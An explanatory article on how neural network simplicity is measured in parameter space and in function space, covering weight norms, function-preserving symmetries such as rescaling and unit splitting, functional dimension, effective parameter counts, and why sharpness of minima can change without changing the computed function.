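# Parameter-space and function-space measures of neural network simplicity

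## What is the difference between simple weights and a simple function?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers call a trained network simple in two senses. Its weights are simple if there are few of them, they are small, they compress well, or the network tolerates small errors in them. The function it computes is simple if the output varies smoothly with the input or a short program reproduces it. A network can be simple in one sense but not the other, because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function.

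*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that classical learning theory guarantees good predictions only when the class of available models is small. Yet modern networks, which can fit almost anything, reach zero error on their training examples and still predict new examples well. This puzzle led to interest in simplicity, because a popular explanation is that training favours the simplest of the many models that fit. Testing that explanation requires specifying whether "simplest" refers to the network's weights or to the function they compute.

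### Networks, training and the generalization gap

Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU, relu(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Units form layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a classifier, the last layer gives one raw score, called a logit, per class. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit.

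Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the correct answers on the training data. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in weight space that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which under plain gradient descent is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the loss.

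The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss, as defined in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Some authors use error rates instead of losses. A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" for every picture in a balanced ten-class dataset is wrong 90% of the time in both training and testing, so its gap is about zero.

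### Parameter space, function space and the map between them

Parameter space is the set of all possible settings θ of a given architecture's weights and biases. Function space is the set of input-output functions that the architecture can compute. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) formally defines the parameter-function map, which takes each θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those parameters. Gradient descent changes θ, but predictions on new data depend only on f_θ.

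The map from parameters to functions is many-to-one. For example, Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs allow 128 input patterns, so the network can compute at most 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Its roughly 2,000 real-valued weights and biases have infinitely many settings, so many settings must produce the same function.

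Networks with real-valued outputs need a different argument, which uses the fact that relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for any positive α. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by α and dividing the weights out of it by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) call two such weight settings "observationally equivalent" in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. This rescaling is one of several changes to the weights that preserve the function.

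The two spaces also differ in what counts as nearby. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a local minimum in parameter space need not be a local minimum in function space. Training can stop where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, even though a slightly different function in the same function space would have a lower loss.

### A ramp and a bump

The measures can disagree on two functions of a single number x, a ramp and a bump. The ramp is relu(x), which is 0 for x ≤ 0 and rises with slope 1 for x > 0. The bump is relu(x) − 2relu(x−1) + relu(x−2), a triangle that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, returns to 0 at x = 2, and is 0 everywhere else. A network with one hidden layer of three ReLU units can compute either function.

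Suppose the network computes the ramp using one unit with input weight 100 and output weight 0.01, and all weights of the other two units are zero. The output is 0.01 × relu(100x) = relu(x). The sum of squared weights is 100² + 0.01², or about 10,000.

Now suppose the network computes the bump with balanced units, meaning that each unit's input and output weights have the same magnitude. The two outer units have weights of size 1, so each adds 2 to the sum of squared weights. The middle unit's weights must multiply to −2, so they are √2 and −√2, and they add 4, for a total of 8. The sum excludes biases, and *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) also excludes them in its analysis of such networks. The weight norm is the square root of the sum, about 100 for the ramp and 2.8 for the bump, so the bump is far simpler by that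 measure.

A natural measure on the function itself is its total change of slope, which is the sum of the sizes of all its bends. The ramp bends once, from slope 0 to slope 1, for a total of 1. The bump's slope goes from 0 to 1, then to −1, then back to 0, for a total of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the ramp is simpler by this measure.

The sum of 10,000 comes from an arbitrary choice of weights. The same ramp has a sum of 2 if its input and output weights are both 1, and the disagreement disappears if one measures each function by the smallest sum that can produce it. The total change of slope depends only on the graph, so the choice of weights does not affect it.

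Function-space measures can still disagree about which function is simpler. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores a function by its total variation, which is the sum of the absolute changes in output along a straight line from one training example to another, averaged over many such lines. On a single line from x = −1 to x = 3, the ramp's output changes by 3 in all and the bump's by 2, which makes the bump simpler again. Both scores are properties of the function itself, but they measure different things, so somebody has to choose between them.

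### The main measures

| Measure | Space | What one computes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Parameter | Number of weights, or number of nonzero weights |
| Weight norm | Parameter | Square root of the sum of squared weights |
| Sharpness | Parameter | How fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly |
| Distance from initialization | Parameter | Norm of the trained weights minus the starting weights |
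| Compressed size | Parameter | Bits needed to store the weights at acceptable accuracy |
| Output description length | Function | Length of the compressed list of outputs on a fixed set of inputs |
| Frequency content | Function | How much of the output consists of rapid oscillation as the input moves |
| Input sensitivity | Function | How much, or how often, the output changes when the input changes slightly |

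Parameter count is the oldest and crudest of these measures. It gives the same score to every function an architecture can represent, unless one counts only the nonzero weights. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) reports that models of equal size can behave differently in distillation, where one network learns to imitate another, and concludes that parameter count alone is not a sufficient proxy for the complexity of the function. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) argue that when a network has many more weights than training examples, its size may indicate little about which functions learning favours. They add that limiting the magnitude of the weights can control complexity, in some cases regardless of the number of units.

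Function-space measures require a choice of inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues' network had seven binary inputs, so they could use all 128 combinations. They wrote the outputs as a string of zeros and ones and measured its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when the string repeats earlier patterns. They also tried the length of the shortest Boolean formula and two sensitivity measures. The scores correlated with one another, but the measures differed in which regularities they detected. There are too many possible images to list, so measures for image networks use a sample of inputs. Teney and colleagues sample paths between training examples, and found that total variation along these paths closely tracks a measure based on Fourier frequencies. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also proposes a frequency-based measure, partly because earlier measures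 relied on carefully controlled datasets.

### Three meanings of "the same function"

In the strict sense, two networks compute the same function if they give equal outputs on every possible input, which for classifiers means equal logits. Dinh and colleagues define equivalence this way, and rescaling satisfies the definition exactly. However, adding one constant to all the logits for an input leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Cheng and colleagues remove the effect of such constants before they compute their "function norm", the overall size of the logits on a fixed reference dataset.

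In a looser sense, two networks compute the same function if they predict the same labels. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes soft predictions (scores or probabilities) from hard predictions (the winning class), and networks can agree on the hard ones alone. For example, a two-class network with logits 2 and 0 gives the winning class a probability of 88%. Doubling both logits raises that to 98%, which leaves the labels unchanged but changes the loss and doubles the function norm. Valle Pérez and colleagues work with labels throughout, so they count the original and doubled networks as the same function. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they identify a function with its labels on a random sample of 1,000 images, so two networks that agree on those images count as the same even if they disagree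 on others.

The weakest meaning is equal outputs on the training data. The ramp and the bump coincide for every x up to 1. If all the training inputs lie there, the two functions have the same training loss, though at x = 3 one gives 3 and the other 0. Savarese and colleagues found a similar difference between trained networks when they fitted ten points with a network of 20 hidden units and another of 100, under a small penalty on the weights. Both networks fitted the points with the lowest possible weight penalty, but they computed visibly different functions. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes a way to create such differences deliberately by training on the real data plus an "attack set". This keeps the training error at zero but makes performance on new data worse. Valle Pérez and colleagues recount an earlier experiment of this kind in which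 the test error ranged from a few percent to nearly 100%.

Agreement on a test set is between these meanings. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may only mean that the inputs are easy, and that differences tend to appear on unfamiliar inputs.

### Simple does not mean "generalizes well"

Whether a network generalizes depends on the data it is given after training. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) use this point in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* to argue against treating good generalization as an intrinsic property of a network. In the example above, the ramp's total change of slope is 1 whatever the test data are, but if the true relationship is the bump, the ramp predicts worse than the bump even though it is simpler.

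Real tasks of that kind exist. Teney and colleagues compared ordinary ReLU networks with networks whose activation functions they had optimized for each dataset. The optimized functions helped very little with image classification. They helped clearly when the network had to predict the class number as a quantity from the same images, and accuracy rose with the complexity of the learned function. On 16 tabular datasets, the networks with optimized functions closed the gap to decision trees, which usually beat neural networks on such data. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the fact that tabular data often require a function that changes abruptly, for example from one day of the week to the next.

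Researchers often validate a measure of simplicity by showing that it predicts generalization. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits polynomials to a network's output along paths between data points and averages their coefficient-weighted degree. Across 27 training configurations of an image classifier, this "effective degree" correlated with the generalization gap more strongly than sharpness did. This is good evidence that effective degree is a useful predictor, but it is evidence that effective degree measures simplicity only if we already assume that simpler functions generalize better. A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the measure of simplicity more directly, by showing that it correctly ranks polynomial targets of known degree.

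Sterkenburg and colleagues make the strongest version of this objection. They find that the classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, with no comparable theorem for an individual model's low norm or short description. In their view, the word "simplicity" is then used in place of a proof. Valle Pérez and colleagues offer a bound on expected error that tightens when random weights are more likely to produce functions that fit the data, but to apply it to trained networks they assume that SGD samples the zero-error weights almost uniformly.

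Weight decay often improves test performance, but this does not show that a network with a small weight norm is simple or generalizes well. Cheng and colleagues note that a penalty can help during training even when the penalized quantity is a poor way to compare trained networks. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and a method designed to seek flat regions often led to sharper solutions that nonetheless generalized better. They suggest that the better networks had learned more complex functions. If so, a network can generalize better without being simpler.

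Equal test error is an even weaker condition than equal labels, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained an image network with two standard optimizers at the same learning rate. The path norm, a measure built from products of weights along every path from input to output, went from values starting near 100,000 to values near 0.1, while the test error barely changed. This is strong evidence against the path norm as a predictor of error, but it does not show whether the optimizers found the same function.

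## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged?

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known changes to the weights that preserve a network's function, called symmetries. One example is rescaling, which gave the ramp a weight norm of 100. A simplicity measure computed from the weights describes the function only if it stays the same under all symmetries.

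Most changes that leave the function unchanged act on two neighbouring layers. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into a layer of hidden units, with one row per unit, and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it, with one column per unit. Together they compute W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the nonlinear function each unit applies. Each unit's bias changes in the same way as its row of W₁, so the formulas below omit it.

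| Change | Where it works | New weights | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder units | Any layer whose units share one σ | PW₁ and W₂P⁻¹, with P a permutation matrix | Same |
| Rescale units | ReLU layers | DW₁ and W₂D⁻¹, with D diagonal and positive | Can change |
| Flip signs | tanh layers | SW₁ and W₂S, with S diagonal and entries ±1 | Same |
| Insert an invertible matrix | Neighbouring linear layers (no σ) | GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ | Can change |
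| Insert an invertible matrix | Attention, queries and keys | W_Q G⁻¹ and W_K Gᵀ | Can change |
| Insert an invertible matrix | Attention, values and outputs | W_V G⁻¹ and G W_O | Can change |
| Scale before normalization | Layers that feed batch normalization | DW₁, with no other change | Can change |
| Split a unit | ReLU layers | (w, a) becomes two units (w/√2, a/√2) | Same |
| Add an inactive unit | Any layer | Any weights in, zero weights out | Same or larger |

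Reordering the units in a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 40 units has 40! orderings, or about 8 × 10^47. They all have the same weight norm, but they lie at different distances from the starting weights. Negating both a tanh unit's input and its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two minus signs cancel.

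Two linear layers with nothing between them compute W₂W₁x, so replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible G. A ReLU between the layers rules out most choices of G because it acts on each unit separately. Only reorderings and positive rescalings of the units commute with the ReLU for every input.

Attention, the main component of the transformer networks used in language models, contains linear products of this kind. An attention head scores each pair of positions in a text by multiplying a query vector from one position with a key vector from the other. The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and G cancels inside it. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, also enter only as a product. If W_Q and W_K are each 768 × 64, they together hold 98,304 weights, and G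 has 64² = 4,096 free entries, so moving these weights along about 4% of their independent directions leaves the function unchanged.

Batch normalization subtracts a unit's average over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10, so the result stays the same. (Software adds a small constant to the variance, so the result does change very slightly.) No other layer has to compensate, so the norm of these weights can take any positive value without affecting the function, though it does affect later training.

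In the final layer of a classifier, one change to the weights can change the logits but leaves the softmax probabilities the same. Suppose that the weight matrix W has one row per class, and that h is the vector of activations that enters the layer. Adding the same vector v to every row turns W into W + 1vᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. This adds v·h to every logit, which doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that the choice of v can make the norm of W arbitrarily large, and that subtracting the average row from every row gives the unique version with the smallest norm. Some statisticians instead choose one class as a reference and set its row to zero. Opazo's formula implies that the squared norm of W is then twice that of the centred version, on average over the choice of class.

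### Splitting a unit

Rescaling a unit multiplies its incoming weights by a factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. Every path through the unit includes one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factor cancels and the path norm stays the same. Splitting a unit does change the path norm.

Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, and replace it with two units that each have weights (w/√2, a/√2). Each new unit contributes

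(a/√2) · relu(w·x/√2) = ½ · a · relu(w·x),

so the two together reproduce the original unit on every input. The measures respond differently:

- The parameter count doubles.
- The squared weight norm does not change. Each new unit contributes (|w|² + a²)/2, and there are two of them.
- The L2 path norm falls by a factor of √2. Each path used to have the product wᵢa and now has wᵢa/2, but there are twice as many paths. The sum of squared products is therefore 2 × |w|²a²/4, half of what it was.

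For the ramp with both weights equal to 1, the split leaves the squared weight norm at 2 but lowers the path norm from 1 to 0.71. Splitting the unit into k copies with weights (w/√k, a/√k) lowers the path norm by a factor of √k, so a wide enough network can compute the ramp with a path norm arbitrarily close to zero. The L1 path norm, which sums the absolute values of the products, does not change.

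Splitting a unit's outgoing weight unevenly between two copies can instead raise the weight norm. If both copies keep the incoming weights w, their outgoing weights can be any two numbers that add up to a, such as 100a and −99a. Similarly, a unit with zero outgoing weights can have any incoming weights. In a ReLU network, units after the first hidden layer receive only inputs that are zero or positive, so a unit with negative incoming weights and a negative bias always outputs zero, and its outgoing weights can take any value.

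### Are the lists complete?

If reordering and rescaling were the only changes that preserve the function, one could put every network into a standard form and compare weights directly. Researchers call a weight setting identifiable if the function determines it up to the standard changes for that architecture.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units compute the same function only if they differ by reordering and sign flips of the hidden units. Zhao and colleagues list similar theorems for several other designs, including networks of Gaussian bumps and some networks with polynomial activations. For attention layers without the softmax step, the complete list of changes that preserve the function is known: the invertible-matrix changes and one additional scaling. Restoring the softmax is conjectured to remove only the additional scaling,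 and numerical checks support this.

ReLU networks are harder to analyze because each unit outputs zero on part of the input space, and weights that would matter only there have no effect. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that if no layer is wider than the one before it, some weight settings have no function-preserving changes beyond reordering and rescaling, at least when compared only with other non-degenerate settings. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that such settings also exist when every layer is at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended the result in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two, and removed the restriction to non-degenerate settings.

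The word "most" in that title refers to architectures. The theorem guarantees an open set of identifiable settings, meaning that small changes to the weights do not leave the set, but it does not give the set's size. Other regions of the same parameter space can contain additional function-preserving changes, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. They describe four causes:

- A unit never activates, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
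- Two units in neighbouring layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later ReLU sets to zero the region where some earlier weights made a difference.
- The activations entering a layer all lie in a flat subspace, so tilting a unit's weights out of that subspace makes no difference.

A ReLU network can have hidden symmetries even when it has no redundant units, so removing redundant units is not enough to make its weights unique. Grillo and Montúfar show this by constructing networks in which two units in the last hidden layer are active on every input. These units behave like a linear layer, so one can insert an invertible 2 × 2 matrix there without changing the function. Two of the matrix's four free entries correspond to ordinary rescaling, and the other two give new symmetries. No smaller version of the architecture can compute the same function.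 This happens on an open set of weights, so it is not a rare coincidence.

### Functional dimension

Functional dimension is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the weights can change the function. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition. For any set of inputs, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights form a table with one row for each output at each input and one column for each weight. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. The functional dimension is the highest rank that any set of inputs gives.

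The ramp is a simple example, a single unit a·relu(wx + b) with three parameters. For inputs where it is active, the derivatives with respect to w, b and a are ax, a and wx + b. At w = a = 1 and b = 0 they are x, 1 and x, so two of the three columns are equal and the rank is 2. The direction that leaves the function unchanged is rescaling. The other two correspond to the slope of the ramp and the position of its bend.

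Splitting this unit in two gives six parameters, but the functional dimension is still 2 because the new columns are multiples of the old ones. In this respect, functional dimension is better than the parameter count. Adding a unit relu(x − 1) with an outgoing weight of zero also leaves the ramp unchanged, but it raises the functional dimension to 3, because changing the new outgoing weight would add a second bend. Grigsby and colleagues show that functional dimension can differ between weight settings that compute the same function, so it is not a measure of the function alone.

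Grillo and Montúfar show that, for the architectures covered by their theorem, the largest possible functional dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one rescaling. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights and biases, so its maximum functional dimension is 79,410, about 0.1% lower.

Many weight settings fall short of the maximum functional dimension. In their 2023 experiments, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initial weight settings for each of several architectures and estimated the functional dimension at each setting. The table shows the share that reached the maximum when the input and all hidden layers had the same width.

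| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 layers | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The method can underestimate the dimension but never overestimates it, so the true shares may be higher. With the input fixed at five numbers, the share fell slightly as the hidden layers got wider. These networks were small and untrained, so we can't infer from the percentages how common hidden symmetries are in practical models.

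The choice of inputs matters more than the symmetries. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) call the rank on a fixed set of inputs the batch functional dimension, and prove that reordering and rescaling do not change it. In networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the batch functional dimension fell during training, while the highest rank over all possible inputs stayed close to the parameter count. So almost every weight could still change the function on some input, but fewer independent changes were possible on the digits.

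### What to count instead of parameters

The parameter count gives every function in an architecture the same score, and splitting a unit changes the count without changing the function. Two proposed replacements try to count only the parameters used to fit the data.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, use effective dimensionality, an older idea from Bayesian statistics. It starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, whose eigenvalues λᵢ give the curvature of the loss along different directions in parameter space. The effective dimensionality is

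N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z),

where z is a positive constant that somebody has to choose. A direction with curvature far above z counts as about 1, and one with curvature far below z counts as about 0. For example, with z = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.001, the total is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.001, or about 1.5 effective parameters out of three.

The idea is that the data have determined the weights only in the steep directions. Maddox and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. With k parameters and n < k training examples, the parameters can move in k − n directions without changing any prediction on the training data. They then tested a classifier with 2,181 parameters, trained on 1,000 points in the plane. Moving the weights by about 10 within the 500 flattest directions left every predicted label the same, whereas moving them by 0.1 within the three steepest directions visibly changed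 the boundary between the classes.

They also applied the measure to double descent, a pattern in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains parameters. They tested image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Effective dimensionality followed the test loss once the training loss was near zero, and the widest networks had more parameters but a lower effective dimensionality. Convolutional networks of varying width and depth could have the same number of parameters but quite different test losses. Effective dimensionality again tracked these differences among the networks that fitted the training data.

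In experiments by Maddox and colleagues, effective dimensionality predicted test performance better than parameter count did. But rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the Hessian, and therefore the effective dimensionality, without changing the function. They acknowledge this and compare only models with the same parameterization. Two networks with the same architecture can still differ by such a rescaling, so the comparison also depends on training them in similar ways.

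Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, measure effective parameters from predictions instead of network weights. They treat a learning method as a smoother, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of the n training labels. The number of effective parameters is n times the sum of the squared label weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. A method that always predicts the average label gives each label a weight of 1/n, so it uses n × n × (1/n²) = 1 effective parameter. A method that copies the label of the nearest training example gives that label a weight of 1 and the others 0, so it uses n.

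Curth and colleagues used this count to re-examine earlier demonstrations of double descent outside deep learning. In the decision-tree example, the original researchers added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging more and more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately and found that neither produced a second descent. The peak appeared where the original experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved it. The switch is less obvious in linear regression. With more features than training examples, many solutions fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm. Curth and colleagues prove that this solution is equivalent to fitting only n coefficients to n features constructed from the inputs, where n is the number of training examples.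 Additional features therefore improve the constructed features without increasing the number of fitted coefficients.

When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against effective parameters, the double descent curves became traditional U-shaped curves. They also found that models that fit the training data perfectly tend to use a different number of effective parameters on new inputs than on training inputs, so giving a single count per model can be misleading.

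Rescaling or splitting units cannot affect this count, because it uses predictions. But the evidence comes from trees, boosting and linear regression, and a neural network's predictions are not in general a fixed weighted sum of its training labels. The count also describes a training procedure more than a finished function. It depends on how the predictions would change if the training labels were different, and a network's final weights do not contain that information.

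## Can a minimum be made sharper without changing the function?

Yes, this is possible for ReLU networks and many others. Dinh and colleagues proved in 2017 that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make almost any minimum as sharp as one likes without changing any output. Sharpness is probably the most studied measure of simplicity on the weights, so the result led researchers to look for versions that rescaling cannot change. Several now exist, but most are invariant to only some of the weight changes that preserve the function.

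### Why flat minima seemed simple

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a network at a flat minimum is simple because its weights take fewer bits to write down. They called a minimum flat if it lies in a wide, connected region of weight settings that all give nearly the same error. Any point in the region will do, so one can round the weights coarsely.

Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and the loss stays acceptable if the weight is off by up to 0.05. A grid with spacing 0.1 is then fine enough, and its roughly 20 values take about 4.3 bits to encode. If the tolerable error is only 0.0005, the grid needs about 2,000 values, or 11 bits. Near a minimum, moving a distance δ in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λδ². Quadrupling the curvature therefore halves the tolerable error, so the weight needs one more bit.

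Later authors turned this idea into several different measurements. At a minimum θ with loss L(θ), the common ones are:

- **Volume flatness:** the volume of the largest connected region around θ in which the loss stays below L(θ) + ε, for some chosen tolerance ε.
- **Hessian trace:** the sum of the eigenvalues of the Hessian H. Adding independent random noise of standard deviation ρ to every weight raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the trace, on average.
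- **Top eigenvalue:** the curvature in the steepest direction.
- **Worst-case sharpness:** the largest rise in the loss within a ball of radius ρ around θ, which is about ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue. Dinh and colleagues also divide this rise by 1 + L(θ).

### One function with many curvatures

The smallest useful example is the network f(x) = a·w·x, fitted to the single point (1, 1) with loss L = ½(aw − 1)². Every pair of weights with aw = 1 computes f(x) = x and has zero loss. At any such pair, the second derivative of the loss is w² with respect to a and a² with respect to w, and the mixed derivative is 1. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are therefore 0 and a² + w², so the trace and the top eigenvalue both equal a² + w².

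Suppose a network's function depends only on the product of its two weights, a and w, and its loss is ½(aw − 1)². The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian are both 2 at a = w = 1 and both 100.01 at a = 0.1 and w = 10, although the function is the same. Worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a ball of radius 0.1, also increases, from 0.011 at the first setting to 0.50 at the second, where a step of 0.1 can set a to zero.

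The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve aw = 1, where the function does not change. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out more generally that some of the flatness of a loss surface comes from how weights represent the function. A count of flat directions would include this one, even though it reflects a redundant weight rather than a simple function.

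The bit count from the original argument is less sensitive to this rescaling than the trace is. Keeping the loss below 0.005 requires aw to stay between 0.9 and 1.1. At a = w = 1, either weight alone can move by 0.1. At a = 0.1 and w = 10, a can move by only 0.01, but w can move by 1. On a grid of fixed range, specifying a therefore takes 3.3 more bits and specifying w takes 3.3 fewer, so the total stays the same while the trace rises fiftyfold. The changes cancel because each layer has one weight. If the layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling a whole layer changes the total.

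### How the construction works in general

Dinh and colleagues take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. For any α > 0, they define the map

T_α: (θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two layers. The function stays the same, so L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) for all weights. Differentiating both sides twice gives the new Hessian:

H(T_α θ) = D⁻¹ H(θ) D⁻¹, where D is diagonal with entries α for θ₁ and 1/α for θ₂.

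Second derivatives within the first layer are divided by α², those within the second layer are multiplied by α², and the mixed ones stay the same.

The top eigenvalue therefore has no upper limit. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, it has at least one positive diagonal entry γ. If γ belongs to a first-layer weight, the map changes it to γ/α², which exceeds any given bound when α is small enough. The top eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as each diagonal entry, so both it and the trace exceed the bound too. If γ belongs to a second-layer weight, a large α has the same effect.

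Ignoring a few large eigenvalues does not solve the problem in deeper networks. In a network with K layers, we can divide the weights of every layer except the smallest by β and multiply those of the smallest layer by β^(K−1). If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, this can make at least r − n eigenvalues arbitrarily large. For example, with a rank of 500 and 10 weights in the smallest layer, at least 490 eigenvalues can be made arbitrarily large.

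Volume flatness fails in the opposite way, because every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers is infinitely flat. In the example, the region where aw lies between 0.9 and 1.1 is a strip that gets thinner as w grows but never ends. Its area between w = 1 and w = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in w adds another 0.46. For larger networks, Dinh and colleagues apply T_α to a small box around the minimum where the loss is acceptable. If the layers have different numbers of weights, the map can enlarge the box without limit. If the numbers are equal, the box keeps its volume, but repeated applications with a large enough α produce infinitely many non-overlapping copies, all in one connected region.

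A single choice of α is enough to make worst-case sharpness high. If α shrinks the first layer until its norm equals the radius ρ, the ball around the new weights contains a setting in which the first layer is zero and the network's output is constant. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at least that of the best constant function. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar example for a variant that takes the worst loss over only a random subspace of the ball.

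These results prove that for every minimum that generalizes well, there exists a sharper one that generalizes equally well, so sharpness alone cannot explain generalization. They don't show whether ordinary training ever reaches such lopsided weights, and sharpness might still distinguish between networks trained in similar ways.

### Moving the weights or changing the coordinates

The literature uses "reparameterization" for two different operations. Rescaling moves from one weight vector to another in the same parameter space. A change of coordinates describes the same weights with different numbers.

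Suppose the example keeps a = w = 1 but records the second weight as s = w/10, so that the network is f(x) = 10·a·s·x and s = 0.1. The network is unchanged, but the second derivatives are now 1 for a and 100 for s, and the trace is 101. Dinh and colleagues use nonlinear changes of variable to make one minimum of a loss curve much flatter or sharper than the others.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply that this second problem comes from ignoring the metric, which assigns a length to each small step. Under the usual metric, a step (da, dw) has squared length da² + dw². Since dw = 10·ds, the same step in the new coordinates has squared length da² + 100·ds². The matrix G of this metric is therefore diagonal with entries 1 and 100, and one should measure curvature with G⁻¹H instead of H. The trace of G⁻¹H is 1/1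 + 100/100 = 2, as before. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that at a minimum the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H do not depend on the coordinates, provided that one transforms G along with H.

This does not answer the argument from rescaling. With the usual metric, G⁻¹H still has trace 2 at a = w = 1 and 100.01 at a = 0.1 and w = 10, because these are different points and the metric is the same at both. Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to future work. Their result also holds for any metric, so it guarantees consistency once someone has chosen a metric but provides no way to choose one.

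Dinh and colleagues point out that a function's sensitivity to its inputs depends on how one preprocesses them, for example by standardizing each feature. Measuring the function instead of the weights therefore removes the arbitrary choice of weights but still leaves a choice of input units.

### Sharpness measures that rescaling cannot change

A metric that measures only relative changes does account for rescaling. If the squared length of a step is da²/a² + dw²/w², then the trace of G⁻¹H is a²w² + w²a², which equals 2 wherever aw = 1.

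**Adaptive sharpness** applies this idea to the worst-case measure. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define it as

max L(θ + δ) − L(θ), over all δ with ‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. A weight of 10 may therefore move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. If A is a diagonal matrix that rescales the weights without changing the loss, the allowed region around Aθ is exactly A applied to the region around θ. The two regions contain the same functions, so the maximum is the same. This proof covers rescaling of single units as well as whole layers. Dividing by the norm of a layer instead would not be enough, since rescaling one unit changes that norm by a different factor.

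The version used in practice is not exactly invariant to rescaling. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant η to the diagonal of T for stability. With η = 0.01, this enlarges the allowed perturbation by 1% for a weight of 1 and by 10% for a weight of 0.1. Biases also break the invariance. Kwon and colleagues find that the measure ignores shifts in the biases only if their entries in T are constant, but rescaling a unit rescales its bias too, and constant entries don't adjust for that. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) describes the resulting training method as only partly scale-invariant.

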